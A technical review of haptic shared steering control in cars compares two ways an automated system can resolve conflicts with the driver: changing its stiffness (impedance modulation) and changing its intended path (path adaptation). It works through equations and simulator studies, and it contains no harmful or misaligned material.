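# Impedance Modulation and Path Adaptation in Shared Driving: Two Ways to Resolve Conflict Between Driver and Automation

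## How a driver and an automated system share a steering wheel

In haptic shared control, a driver and an automated driving system both apply torque, or turning force, to one steering wheel, and each can sense the other's effort through it. The driver turns the wheel by hand, and the automation turns it with an electric motor on the steering column. This suits cars that can steer themselves much of the time but still need a driver. According to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), most driving automation on sale is partial, meaning that the car handles steering and speed while the driver supervises and stays legally responsible. The study examines whether such a driver keeps meaningful human control, which roughly means that the car responds to the relevant human reasons and that a person can answer for what it does.

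The driver and the automation will sometimes aim for different steering angles. The automation can respond with impedance modulation, in which it keeps its intended path but changes its impedance, which is how strongly it resists when something pushes the wheel away from its target angle. Alternatively, it can use path adaptation and change its path to suit the driver.

### Trading, mixing and sharing control

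In a 1978 report on undersea robots, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished shared control, in which human and computer work at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) keep that distinction in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* and exclude traded control from their definition of shared control.

In traded control, either the driver or the automation has full control at any moment. With cruise control, for example, the driver presses a button to hand over control of speed and taps the brake to take it back. The automation can also take control itself, as an emergency braking system does when a collision is too close for the driver to react. Both examples come from *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020). George and colleagues built a version for steering that needs no button. When the driver applies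 more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, roughly the pull of a small apple hanging from the rim, the automation's input drops to zero and the driver steers alone. Once the driver's torque has stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the motor gradually takes over again.

The problem with trading control is the handover. It takes time, the driver may be wrong about their own mode or the system's, and a driver who has stopped paying attention may not know what is happening on the road. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, regard overtrust as the main drawback: drivers rely on the automation and then can't retake control at short notice. Even so, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues prefer trading when the driver has ample time to get back into the task, since the driver can then safely attend to something else. They also concede that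 there is no solid evidence that shared control solves the problems of traded control, partly because researchers, including themselves, have mostly compared shared control with manual driving.

Input mixing keeps both parties active but removes the physical link between them. It needs a steer-by-wire car, in which electronics rather than a steering column connect the wheel to the tyres. Software takes the driver's command u_D and the automation's command u_A and blends them:

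u = λ·u_A + (1 − λ)·u_D

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the driver turns the wheel 20 degrees, the automation's command is straight ahead, and λ is 0.4. The car then steers as if the driver had turned the wheel 12 degrees, and the driver cannot directly feel the difference through the wheel. Marcano and colleagues observe that the automation can have final authority because the software sets λ.

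In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply torque to the steering wheel and respond to each other through it. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare this to two people moving a piece of furniture, each of whom can feel through the load where the other is heading. *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, by Griffiths and Gillespie, describes an early version in which a motor pulled the wheel towards a moving target angle, with a torque proportional to the wheel's distance from it. To the driver this could feel like a rut in the road, which guides the tyres but can be steered out of with enough effort. In a simulator study with 11 participants, the assistance improved lane keeping by at least 30% and reduced visual demand on the driver by 29%.

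Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, call the stiffness of that spring the level of haptic authority. A stiff spring makes the automation hard to overrule when it is wrong, while a weak one gives little help when it is right. They add that drivers always remain in control only if designers keep the motor's forces below what a person can produce. Without that limit, a driver could feel a disagreement through the wheel but be unable to overrule the automation. The limit is easy to overlook, and the motor on Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator could deliver up to 66 newton-metres.

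### A two-level model of both parties

In *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, Izadi and Ghasemi (2020) describe the driver and the automation with the same two-level structure. The upper level decides where to go and outputs an intent, which is the steering angle that the driver or automation is aiming for. The lower level turns that intent into torque on the wheel.

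The driver's upper level is perception and judgement, and the lower level is the arms and hands. The automation's upper level is a planning program, and its lower level is a motor controller. Planners vary in complexity. Bhardwaj and colleagues used one that searched for the best steering over the next six seconds and repeated the search every 0.3 seconds, whereas the automation in George and colleagues' simulator followed a recorded path. Either way, the motor controller receives a target angle and works to bring the wheel to it.

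Impedance determines how the wheel angle that a driver or automated system intends is turned into torque. Two of its parts matter here, stiffness and damping. Stiffness is the torque that either party applies for each unit of angle between the wheel and its target, measured in newton-metres per radian (a radian is about 57 degrees). It works like a spring, pushing back harder the further the wheel is from the target. Damping resists the wheel's speed rather than its distance from the target, so it adds no torque when the wheel is at rest.

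Izadi and Ghasemi give the motor controller moderate stiffness and damping so that the driver can turn the wheel against the motor, a property engineers call "back-drivability". An infinitely stiff motor would hold its angle whatever the driver did, so the driver could not steer the car.

### How drivers stiffen their arms

A driver can stiffen their hold on the steering wheel by gripping it tighter and tensing their muscles. The key mechanism is co-contraction, the tensing of muscles that pull a joint in opposite directions. *Key Insights into Hand Biomechanics* explains that the opposing forces partly cancel, while each active muscle adds stiffness. A driver can therefore hold the wheel more firmly without turning it. Relaxing, with the hands still on the wheel, lets the automation move it more easily.

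The stiffness of a driver's arms varies widely. In *Vehicle Active Steering Control System Based on Human Mechanical Impedance Properties*, Tanaka, Yamada and colleagues fixed the hands of six male students to a steering wheel with casts and measured how their arms responded to brief disturbances. Stiffness was lowest with the arms relaxed and the wheel centred, and it rose with steering angle and with the torque the students were holding. Average stiffness ranged from about 8 to about 52 newton-metres per radian, which means that moving the wheel ten degrees takes about 1.4 newton-metres when the arms are least stiff and about 9 when they are most stiff. Van Driel (2015), in *Influence of steering wheel stiffness and road width on drivers' neuromuscular stiffness*, summarises earlier measurements in which arm compliance (how far the arms give way to a given force) varied by a factor of ten.

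The effect of muscle tension on damping is less clear. *Musculoskeletal Driver Model for the Steering Feedback Controller* (Schenk, Chugh and colleagues, 2021) reports Pick and Cole's finding that tensing opposed muscles raises both stiffness and damping. But Tanaka and colleagues found that damping around the wheel's axis was highest in relaxed arms. Stiffness is so far the safer quantity to build on, and it alone determines where the wheel comes to rest.

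A driver's arms can stiffen for reasons other than wanting control. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020) reviews Pick and Cole's finding that arms stiffen when a driver merely opposes a steady torque. Resisting the automation therefore makes drivers stiffer whether or not they have decided to take over. Drivers also stiffen on narrow roads and at high speed, according to research that van Driel cites. In van Driel's own test with 11 drivers, arms were also stiffer on narrower roads, but the difference was statistically significant under only one of three steering-wheel settings.

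### Where the wheel settles

The model now gives a torque law for each party. Let θ be the actual wheel angle, ω its rate of turn and α its angular acceleration. The subscripts H and A stand for human and automation, so θ_H and θ_A are the two intents, and ω_H and ω_A are the rates at which those intents change. K is stiffness, B is damping and J_H is the inertia of the driver's arms. Leaving out the gearing between motor and column, Izadi and Ghasemi's laws are:

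τ_H = K_H·(θ_H − θ) + B_H·(ω_H − ω) − J_H·α

τ_A = K_A·(θ_A − θ) + B_A·(ω_A − ω)

The driver and the automated system each pull the wheel towards their own intended angle, in proportion to their stiffness and to how far the wheel is from that angle. The remaining terms matter only during movement.

Now let both intents hold steady until the wheel stops. The rates and the acceleration are then zero, and only the stiffness terms survive. A wheel at rest has no net torque on it, so, with the torque from the road left out, the two pulls must cancel:

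K_H·(θ_H − θ) + K_A·(θ_A − θ) = 0

Collecting the terms in θ gives the wheel angle:

**θ = (K_H·θ_H + K_A·θ_A) / (K_H + K_A)**

The wheel settles at the average of the driver's and the automation's intended angles, weighted by the stiffness of each. If the driver aims for 30 degrees to the right and the automation for 10, and the driver is three times as stiff, the wheel stops at 25 degrees. On a real road the tyres also pull the wheel towards straight ahead, so it would stop a little short of 25 degrees.

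The equation has the same form as the one for input mixing, with K_A / (K_H + K_A) in place of λ. The software sets the weight in input mixing, whereas here it depends on both the driver and the automation, and the driver can change it at any moment by tensing or relaxing. Control authority, the degree to which one party determines the actual steering angle, is in this sense an outcome of the interaction. Izadi (2022), in *Towards Explainable Robots*, counts this among the main attractions of haptic shared control.

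Under the same laws, a relaxed driver aiming far to the right and a tense driver aiming slightly to the right can produce the same torque, so the automation cannot infer the driver's intent from a torque sensor alone. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020) therefore proposes estimating the driver's impedance separately, using grip force as a proxy.

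### When the two intents differ

Averaging works well enough when the two intents are close, but it can fail badly when they are not. For example, a car may be approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road, with room to pass on either side. If the driver aims for 20 degrees to the right and the automation aims for 20 degrees to the left, with equal stiffness, the equation puts the wheel at zero and the car drives straight into the obstacle, even though either path alone would have been safe.

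Izadi and colleagues reproduced this deadlock in a computer simulation, where the wheel angle stayed close to zero when the driver and automation had opposed intents and the automation's impedance was fixed. The driver was also simulated, so the result confirms the mechanics but doesn't show how people would react. A real driver would feel the motor pulling the other way. A sensor between the driver's side and the motor's side of the steering column can measure this opposition as differential torque, which researchers use as an index of conflict.

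The starkest conflict is reverse intent, where the driver and the automation aim in opposite directions. Izadi lists several others, including one in which a party supplies no input because it has not detected the obstacle. An automation that has missed an obstacle still steers along the road, so it resists a driver who swerves. If the two are equally stiff on a straight road, a driver aiming for 20 degrees would get only 10, and would have to tense up or aim for a larger angle to reach 20. Griffiths and Gillespie built this situation into their experiment by using an automation that could follow the road but had no information about obstacles, so participants had to overpower it each time they steered round one.

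The driver and the automation may also agree on which side to pass an obstacle but differ over how much to steer. If they estimate the obstacle's size or distance differently, one will steer too much or too little by the other's estimate. They may also differ in timing. If one starts to turn while the other is still holding straight, they pull against each other for a while even though their paths are nearly the same. Izadi also lists unwanted extra inputs as a source of conflict, such as disturbances that reach the wheel from the road.

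In *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, Mbanisi, Kimpara and colleagues (2022) sort conflicts more coarsely, by whether the driver and the automation have planned different manoeuvres or different trajectories for the same manoeuvre. The distinction is useful because a compromise between two trajectories for the same manoeuvre is often drivable. If one party plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, there is no drivable compromise, and one of them has to prevail or change its plan.

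Izadi names three ways for the automation to resolve the obstacle conflict. It can apply less torque and yield control to the driver, apply more torque and gain control, or adopt the driver's path and also pass on the right. Yielding control lowers K_A in the wheel-angle equation and gaining control raises it, while θ_A still points left. Adopting the driver's path changes θ_A but can leave K_A unchanged.

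## How changing stiffness differs from changing the intended path

In the wheel-angle equation, impedance modulation changes the automation's stiffness, K_A, and path adaptation changes its intended angle, θ_A. A controller can also change both at once. Izadi and Ghasemi say the automation would ideally optimise its intended angle and impedance together, but their own controller takes θ_A as given and computes only the changes in stiffness and damping, so it uses impedance modulation alone.

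### The obstacle example in numbers

Suppose again that the driver means to pass the obstacle on the right and the automation means to pass it on the left. Counting right as positive, let θ_H be +0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) and θ_A be −0.5. The driver's stiffness, K_H, is 1 newton-metre per radian, which is the starting value in the simulations by Izadi and colleagues. If the automation yields by lowering K_A to 0.1, the wheel settles at

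θ = (1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5)) / (1 + 0.1) ≈ +0.41

and the driver holds it there with a torque of 1 × (0.5 − 0.41), or about 0.09 newton-metres. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table. The last column shows where the wheel goes if the driver then lets go.

| Automation's response | K_A (N·m/rad) | θ_A (rad) | Wheel angle (rad) | Driver's torque (N·m) | Wheel angle after release (rad) |
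|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its path, equal stiffness | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.5 |
| Keeps its path, yields | 0.1 | −0.5 | +0.41 | 0.09 | −0.5 |
| Keeps its path, gains control | 10 | −0.5 | −0.41 | 0.91 | −0.5 |
| Adopts the driver's path | any above 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

Equal stiffness again produces deadlock, with the driver applying 0.5 newton-metres. When the automation yields, the wheel turns to about four fifths of the driver's intended angle. When the automation gains control, the car goes left by the same amount, and the driver feels ten times as much resistance as when it yields. If the automation adopts the driver's path, the wheel reaches +0.5 with no opposing torque, however stiff the motor is.

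The torques in the table are small because the driver's stiffness is well below the averages Tanaka and colleagues measured. Only the ratio of K_A to K_H affects where the wheel settles, so multiplying both by ten would leave every angle unchanged and make every torque ten times larger.

Yielding and adopting the driver's path look alike here, since in both cases the car passes on the right and the driver feels little or no resistance. But an automation that yields gives the driver much less help in holding the wheel steady. Suppose a rut pushes on the wheel with 0.5 newton-metres. The driver's and the automation's stiffnesses add, so the wheel turns by 0.5 / (K_H + K_A). That is 0.45 radians if the automation has yielded, but 0.25 if it has adopted the driver's path and kept K_A at 1.

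At K_A = 0 the automation has no influence and the driver steers manually. Izadi and colleagues' controller replaces any negative stiffness with zero. But negative stiffness is physically possible, and it makes changing the stiffness harder to distinguish from changing the path. Abbink and colleagues describe a design by Della Penna and others that lowers the wheel's stiffness around the angle that would steer into an obstacle, sometimes below zero. The motor then pushes the wheel away from that angle, to whichever side the driver has started to turn. This changes the stiffness, but it works against the automation's original aim, as a change of path would.

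### Letting go of the wheel

When the driver releases the wheel, K_H drops to zero and the wheel-angle equation reduces to θ = θ_A. In the first three rows of the table the wheel moves to −0.5, and in the last it stays at +0.5. Yielding removes most of the automation's resistance but doesn't change its intended path. A driver who has steered right against a weakened motor has to keep holding the wheel to stay on that path. If they take the light wheel to mean that the automation now intends the same path and relax too early, the car will start to steer left, perhaps into the obstacle beside it.

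On a real road the tyres also pull a released wheel towards the centre, which changes the result for a weak motor. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*, gave their simulator's wheel a stiffness of 4.2 newton-metres per radian. With that stiffness, the released wheel in the example would settle at about −0.35 radians if the automation had gained control, −0.10 at equal stiffness between driver and automation, and −0.01 if the automation had yielded. So θ_A determines which way the wheel turns, and K_A determines how far and how fast. If the automation had yielded almost completely, the car would continue roughly straight ahead, which may be no safer.

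The planner may also have revised its path before the driver let go. If it keeps repeating its search, as Bhardwaj and colleagues' planner did, a search starting from a car already moving right could well find that passing on the right is now best. The wheel would then stay to the right after release. But this would be a change of path, which lowering the stiffness does not guarantee.

### One torque, more than one explanation

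The driver cannot tell from the force on the wheel alone whether the automation has changed its stiffness or its intended path. Suppose the wheel is at +0.4 radians. An automation with stiffness K_A = 1 and a target angle of −0.5 radians applies a torque of 1 × (−0.5 − 0.4), or −0.9 newton-metres. An automation with K_A = 0.5 and a target angle of −1.4 radians applies 0.5 × (−1.4 − 0.4), which is also −0.9. The driver feels the same pull in both cases, even though the second automation is half as stiff and is steering toward a much sharper left turn.

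This ambiguity matters most when the pull is light. At the same wheel angle, a pull of 0.09 newton-metres to the left could come from an automation that has lowered its stiffness K_A to 0.1 and kept its intended angle θ_A at −0.5, or from one that has kept K_A at 1 and moved θ_A to +0.31, most of the way to the driver's intended angle. If we again ignore the tyres, the wheel settles at −0.5 in the first case and +0.31 in the second when the driver lets go.

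A driver could tell the automation's stiffness from its aim by moving the wheel, because a stiffer spring changes its pull more over the same distance. In the example with a pull of 0.9, turning the wheel from +0.4 back to 0 would reduce the pull to 0.5 if K_A is 1, but only to 0.7 if K_A is 0.5. This works only while stiffness and aim both stay constant, and an adaptive system may change either in response to the driver's movement. A driver avoiding an obstacle also has little time to experiment. Even a driver who judged both correctly would learn only the steering angle the automation is aiming for now, not the manoeuvre it has planned for the next few seconds.

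The automation cannot read the driver's intent from torque alone either. A push of 0.5 newton-metres on a centred wheel could mean that the driver is aiming for 0.5 radians with a stiffness of 1 newton-metre per radian, or for 0.1 radians with a stiffness of 5. A system that adapts its path to the driver's would therefore have to choose between a swerve and a slight correction, and one that adjusts its impedance to the driver's could misjudge the driver's stiffness by a factor of five.

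Izadi and colleagues avoided the problem in their simulations by assuming that the automation knew both the driver's intent and the driver's impedance. For later experiments with people, they planned to use grip force as a proxy for impedance and to tell participants which path to follow, so that the intent would be known in advance. Prescribing the path only works in a laboratory. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, which Smisek, Mugge and colleagues tested with eight people, grip force instead directly set the authority of the guidance, so that it could serve as a manual override. Grip force is a separate signal from steering torque, but it doesn't indicate where the person wants to go.

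### The four-design-choice architecture

Researchers at TU Delft have built a controller structure that lets designers set the path and the authority separately. *Four design choices for haptic shared control* (van Paassen, Boink and colleagues, 2017) proposed the structure, and Scholtens and colleagues first implemented it. It replaced what they call a meshed controller, which predicted the car's position 0.7 seconds ahead, compared it with the centre of the road and turned the error directly into torque. In that design, changing the path also changed the forces.

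The first design choice is the human-compatible reference, a path that a human driver might take, with a position, heading and steering angle for every point along the road. The second is the strength of haptic feedback, which sets how hard the motor pulls when the car strays from that path. The third is the level of haptic support, which sets how much of the reference's steering the motor supplies in advance, even when the car is on the path. The fourth is the level of haptic authority, the stiffness of the wheel around the automation's intended angle.

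In Scholtens and colleagues' version, the second and third choices together give the motor's torque:

T = K_SoHF·(K_s·Δs + K_ψ·Δψ) + K_LoHS·δ_R

Here Δs is the car's sideways distance from the reference path, Δψ is the error in its heading, and δ_R is the reference's steering angle at the nearest point. K_s and K_ψ weight the two errors, K_SoHF is the strength of haptic feedback, and K_LoHS is the level of haptic support. With the researchers' gains, a car half a metre off the path and pointing two degrees away from it gets a correcting torque of about 0.13 newton-metres. The last term doesn't depend on either error. Scholtens and colleagues compare the feedback term to a teacher who corrects every small deviation, and the support term to one who shows the way.

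Path adaptation changes the reference path, while impedance modulation changes the level of haptic authority. The level of haptic support, which is easily confused with authority, shifts the angle at which the wheel would rest on its own. It can make the motor do nearly all the steering, but it adds no stiffness because its torque is the same wherever the driver holds the wheel. The feedback term isn't wheel stiffness either, because it responds to the car's position and heading and so builds up only once the car has left the path.

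### Driver tests of the architecture

The Delft group has tested the architecture in a fixed-base simulator on empty, single-lane roads with curves. The driver and the automation could disagree about how closely to cut a curve, but not about on which side to pass an obstacle, so the results concern the milder kind of conflict.

Scholtens and colleagues had 16 drivers aged 23 to 28 drive through ten curves at 24 metres per second. The drivers first steered unaided. The researchers then fitted a driver model to their average path and used the result as the reference for everyone. Each participant then drove with the new controller, with the meshed one and with no assistance. The researchers counted a conflict whenever the driver and the controller applied torque in opposite directions. Compared with the meshed controller, the new one reduced conflicts by a factor of 2.3 and driver torque by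 a factor of 3.2. It also reduced driver torque by a factor of 2.8 compared with manual driving. Drivers' ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the conditions.

Both controllers used the same wheel stiffness and the default level of haptic authority, so changing the guidance law alone changed how strong the automation felt, at least as measured by drivers' steering effort. However, the new law changed both the reference path and the support term. Because the feedback torques were similar in size under both controllers, Scholtens and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the support term.

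The reference path also affected conflict, but a closer match to the drivers' average path did not always reduce it. The reference came within 4 centimetres of that average on right-hand curves and within 17 centimetres on left-hand ones, yet there was more conflict on the right. The researchers suggest that drivers liked the error in the left-hand reference because it let them cut the curve as they entered it.

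Huijsing (2022), in *Haptic steering support*, then varied only the level of haptic support, with 18 drivers aged 22 to 57. All drivers had the same reference path, which cut the curves moderately. The six support levels ranged from 0 (manual driving) to 1, at which the controller could drive the road by itself. At level 1, total conflict was 70% lower than at 0.25, the lowest level with any support, and steering effort (the driver's squared torque added up over the run) was 81% lower than in manual driving. The median rating on a ten-point acceptance scale rose from 6.5 at level 0.25 to 9 at level 1. Huijsing, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering*, conclude from the same experiment that drivers accept and prefer a high level of support.

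At a support level of 0.25, drivers spent more effort than in manual driving. The feedback gain was at its full value while the support term was still small, and in the middle of curves drivers worked mainly against the feedback. High support levels had benefits, but some participants found the task slightly boring, and Huijsing warns that it may be hard to keep drivers engaged at those levels. Low conflict can mean either that the driver and the automation agree or that the driver has little left to do.

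### Reference paths fitted to the driver

If conflict comes from a mismatch between paths, an obvious remedy is to give the automation the driver's own path. Scholtens and colleagues report that Boink, van Paassen and colleagues (2014) had already explored this in *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control*. The most detailed test is *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control* (Ghys, 2020), in which 85 people drove manually through 12 curves at 80 kilometres per hour. Ghys sorted them by how they took left-hand and right-hand curves, and the most common combination of styles described 32% of them. No driver naturally followed the centre of the lane, which Ghys describes as the industry standard for guidance.

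About eight weeks later, 32 of them returned, 16 with the most common style and 16 who cut curves. Each drove with four reference paths: the centreline, their own group's average path, the other group's average path, and a path averaged from their own earlier driving. Ghys set these paths before the drive, so the automation did not revise them on the road. Each path had a support level of either 0.5 or 0.92.

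Ghys concludes that the personal path consistently led to the least conflict. The effect was clearest where drivers positioned the car before a curve. Curve cutters who approached a left-hand curve with their own path and the higher support level conflicted with the controller only 1.1% of the time. The higher support level reduced conflict by up to 87% and generally received better ratings.

The path also affected how forceful the guidance seemed. At the higher support level, drivers with the most common style gave their personal path a median satisfaction score of 0.95, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the curve cutters' path −0.42, although the gains were the same. Ghys attributes the low score to guidance that felt very aggressive. The same group gave the centreline 0.88, even though nobody drove it by choice, so drivers can accept a path that isn't their own.

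Some drivers had as little conflict with their group's average path as with their own, because they changed how they drove. Ghys compares two drivers whose natural paths were nearly identical. When the controller guided them along the curve cutters' average path, one kept to their own path and had a great deal of conflict, while the other followed the guidance and had almost none. Half of the drivers with the most common style adopted the curve cutters' style when guided that way at the higher support level, although as a group they rated it badly. Low conflict therefore does not show whether the driver or the automation has adapted. Ghys could explain afterwards why a driver had accepted or resisted the guidance, but could not predict which they would do.

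The measure of conflict also needs careful interpretation, because Ghys found cases in which it was high although drivers applied little torque and gave the guidance some of their best ratings. In these cases, the controller steered slightly more than drivers needed, and they gently corrected it. Huijsing also reports that in a 2021 thesis by Sarah Barendswaard, a co-author of the Scholtens study, full personalisation did not significantly improve drivers' ratings. The evidence that personal paths reduce torque is therefore stronger than the evidence that drivers prefer them.

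None of these driver tests varied the level of haptic authority, which Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink note is usually static. Huijsing varied both haptic authority and the mismatch between paths in computer simulations. When the simulated driver and the automation had the same path, tripling the wheel's stiffness raised the average conflict torque sevenfold, from 0.013 to 0.091 newton-metres. In a separate comparison at the default stiffness, giving the driver a path that cut the curve more sharply than the automation's raised the torque about sixfold, from 0.012 to 0.076 newton-metres.

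The first result seems to contradict the obstacle example, in which two identical aims produce no opposing torque at any stiffness. The difference comes from Huijsing's simulated driver, which steered with more torque when the wheel was stiffer, so at triple stiffness it turned too sharply and the car briefly left the road. The simulated driver also could not tense or relax its arms in response, as a person would. Huijsing therefore does not use the simulations to predict which level of authority drivers would accept, and recommends testing authority with people the same way as support, by varying it alone.

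## How the automation yields or gains control by changing its impedance

An automation that modulates its impedance needs a rule for how stiff to be at each moment. Izadi and colleagues' controller balances providing enough torque for a safe manoeuvre against keeping the driver and the automation from pulling in opposite directions. Izadi and Ghasemi's controller is also designed to limit conflict, but it uses the difference between the wheel's angle and the angle each party intends.

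### Safe torque against disagreement

The controller that Izadi and colleagues designed doesn't set the stiffness directly. It sends a command, Γ, which changes the stiffness over time:

dK_A/dt = α·K_A + β·Γ

Damping follows an equation of the same form. The constant α determines how the stiffness changes without a command from the controller, and β determines how strongly a command affects it. Izadi and colleagues set both to 1 and updated the stiffness every tenth of a second. With those values, the stiffness grows by about 11% at each update unless the controller counteracts the growth, so this automation tends towards taking control. Izadi and Ghasemi set α to −1, which makes the stiffness fall by nearly two thirds in a second unless the controller counteracts the decline. They chose their constants arbitrarily and say that the best speed for exchanging authority still has to be found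 by testing.

To choose Γ, Izadi and colleagues' controller looks 20 updates ahead, or two seconds, and searches for the commands with the lowest total cost. Let P_H be the torque that the driver's intent would produce on a centred wheel, K_H·θ_H plus a damping term, and let P_A be the same for the automation. The cost at each update is

‖ |P_H + P_A| − ε ‖ + ‖ P_H − P_A ‖

where the bars denote size regardless of sign. The first term is the gap between the combined torque and ε, the minimum torque for a safe manoeuvre, which the simulations take as known. The second term is the disagreement.

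In the obstacle example, the two intents are 0.5 radians to either side and the driver's stiffness is 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 newton-metres, a value the researchers used. At equal stiffness the two torques cancel, so the net torque misses ε by 0.1 and the disagreement is 1, for a total cost of 1.1. Lowering the automation's stiffness to 0.1 reduces the total to 0.9, while raising it to 10 increases the total to 9.9, so the cost function favours yielding to this driver.

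The safety term is a crude measure of safety because it counts only the size of the combined torque, so a pull towards the kerb scores the same as an equal pull away from it. It also penalises torque above ε as heavily as torque below it, although ε is supposed to be a minimum.

A larger ε makes the steering firmer but worsens the conflict between driver and automation. In Izadi and colleagues' simulations with opposed intents, the differential torque rose with ε. When the driver and the automation pull in opposite directions, their combined torque is only the difference between their efforts, so one has to overpower the other by more to reach a higher minimum.

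To keep the computation quick, the controller solves the problem by ordinary least squares and only afterwards overwrites any negative stiffness with zero.

In the simulations, the driver's stiffness started at 1, dropped to 0.05 and later rose to 0.75. When the driver's and automation's intents were opposed, the automation became less stiff, and disagreement was much lower than with fixed impedance. The automation's damping also changed at moments of conflict, which the researchers could not yet explain. When the intents matched, the automation tried to match the driver's stiffness. It would therefore relax when the driver relaxed, which is a poor response if the driver has stopped paying attention. Izadi and Ghasemi's controller instead stiffens when the driver's hold is weak.

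### Weighting the two intents

Izadi and Ghasemi's cost function has three terms:

J = w₁·‖θ_H − θ‖ + w₂·‖θ_A − θ‖ + w₃·‖τ_T‖

The first term is the wheel's distance from the driver's intended angle, the second is its distance from the automation's intended angle, and the third is the differential torque τ_T between them. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts.

The controller minimises this cost using model predictive control. It uses a model of the driver's arms, the wheel and the motor to predict the effects of different series of stiffness and damping changes, and looks for the series with the lowest cost. It applies only the first change, then measures the wheel again and repeats the process. To save time, it updates its previous solution at each step instead of solving the whole problem again. It also rules out negative stiffness during the search, whereas Izadi and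 colleagues do so afterwards.

The controller predicts ten steps of 0.01 seconds each, or 0.1 seconds in total. This is long enough to set how firmly the automation holds the wheel, but too short to determine whether the car will clear an obstacle. The controller relies on the planner that supplies θ_A for that.

Izadi and Ghasemi use two sets of weights. To make the automation yield, they set w₁, w₂ and w₃ to 0.2, 0 and 0.8. This is the assistive mode, which they call "autopilot", and it gives no weight to the automation's own intent. To make the automation gain control, in the active-safety mode, they use 0, 0.8 and 0.2, which gives no weight to the driver's intended angle but still penalizes conflict. The table applies both sets to the obstacle example, with the wheel at rest and the driver's stiffness at 1.

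| K_A (N·m/rad) | Wheel angle (rad) | Cost with yielding weights | Cost with gaining weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.41 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −0.41 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

With the yielding weights the lowest stiffness is cheapest, and with the gaining weights the highest is.

However, these weights suit only a driver with very weak arms. The third term is a torque, so unlike the first two, which are angles, it grows with the driver's stiffness. Izadi and Ghasemi's simulated driver had a stiffness of 1 in the yielding cases and 0.1 in the gaining ones, whereas the lowest average that Tanaka and colleagues measured was about 8. Suppose a driver with a stiffness of 8 and an automation aim for angles one radian apart. With the gaining weights, turning the wheel to the automation's angle gives a penalty of 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, while leaving it at the driver's angle gives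 only 0.8. The controller would then yield in the mode meant to take control. Designers would have to retune the weights for real drivers, and perhaps for each one.

### The four simulated cases

In Izadi and Ghasemi's simulations, the driver's intended angle rises to 1 radian over five seconds, stays there for two seconds and then returns to zero. The automation's intended angle is 90% as large, on either the same side or the opposite one. When they first simulated the driver alone, the wheel missed the intended angle by an average of 0.04 radians with a driver stiffness of 1, and by 0.23 radians with a stiffness of 0.1. They treat the stiffer driver's steering as sufficient, so the automation yields, but it takes control from the other driver, whose steering they treat as insufficient.

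When the driver and automation had opposed intents and the automation's impedance was fixed, its stiffness and damping equalled the driver's. The two commands cancelled and the wheel barely moved, whether the driver was stiff or relaxed. Modulating the impedance let the wheel move in both cases, but reduced conflict only when the driver was stiff. In that case, the automation lowered its impedance, the wheel followed the driver's intent and the differential torque fell. When the driver was relaxed, the automation raised its impedance and the wheel moved closer to the automation's intended angle, but the differential torque rose.

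When the driver and the automation steered the same way, the torques were much smaller from the start. The automation still lowered its impedance for the stiff driver, which reduced the disagreement further, and raised it for the relaxed driver to supply the missing effort. A final simulation ran all four cases in sequence, and authority passed back and forth between the driver and the automation.

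A separate part of the controller, not the optimisation, identifies the situation and picks the weights that determine who should prevail. In the simulations, the researchers chose the weights themselves, based on how stiff the driver's arms were. Izadi and Ghasemi list recognising the situation in real time among the problems still to solve. In *Negotiating the Steering Control Authority within Haptic Shared Control Framework*, Izadi, Ghasemi and Karimi Shahri (2020) define four types of conflict and find that the automation should modulate its impedance differently for each.

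Both controllers also have an easier task in simulation than they would in a car, because they are given the driver's intent and impedance and the road applies no torque to the wheel. Leaving out the road torque matters a great deal when the driver's stiffness is so low. The wheel in Scholtens and colleagues' simulator centres itself with a stiffness of 4.2 newton-metres per radian. On that wheel, a driver with a stiffness of 1 who aimed for 1 radian would reach only 0.19 and could hardly take a bend, yet that driver's steering counts as sufficient in these simulations.

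### The energy cost of stiffening

Raising the stiffness while the wheel is away from the motor's target increases the stored energy, and neither 2020 controller guards against this. A motor that pulls like a spring stores energy equal to half its stiffness times the square of the displacement. If the wheel is half a radian from the target and the stiffness jumps from 1 to 10, the stored energy rises from about 0.13 to 1.25 joules, although nobody has moved the wheel. The motor can then release that energy as a sudden movement, and repeated increases can make the system unstable.

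*Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control* (Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for robot arms that lets the stiffness rise only as fast as the power available at that moment allows, for example from a person pushing on the arm. An alternative version scales down the effective displacement of the controller's virtual spring. The paper reports tests of both methods in simulation and on real robots. In a car, such a limit would also restrict how quickly the automation could take control in an emergency, so a designer would have to weigh the safety the limit adds against the danger of a slower takeover.

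The same work shows that multiplying a controller's output by a changing weight is equivalent to changing the controller's stiffness. This makes it possible to compare the 2020 controllers with schemes that scale the motor's torque without reference to impedance.

### Steering round an obstacle the automation has missed

Researchers at LAMIH, a laboratory at the University of Valenciennes in France, studied situations in which the driver sees an obstacle that the automation has not detected. In *Automation-driver cooperative driving in presence of undetected obstacles* (Soualmi, Sentouh and colleagues, 2014), the driver can take over briefly without switching the automation off or having to fight it.

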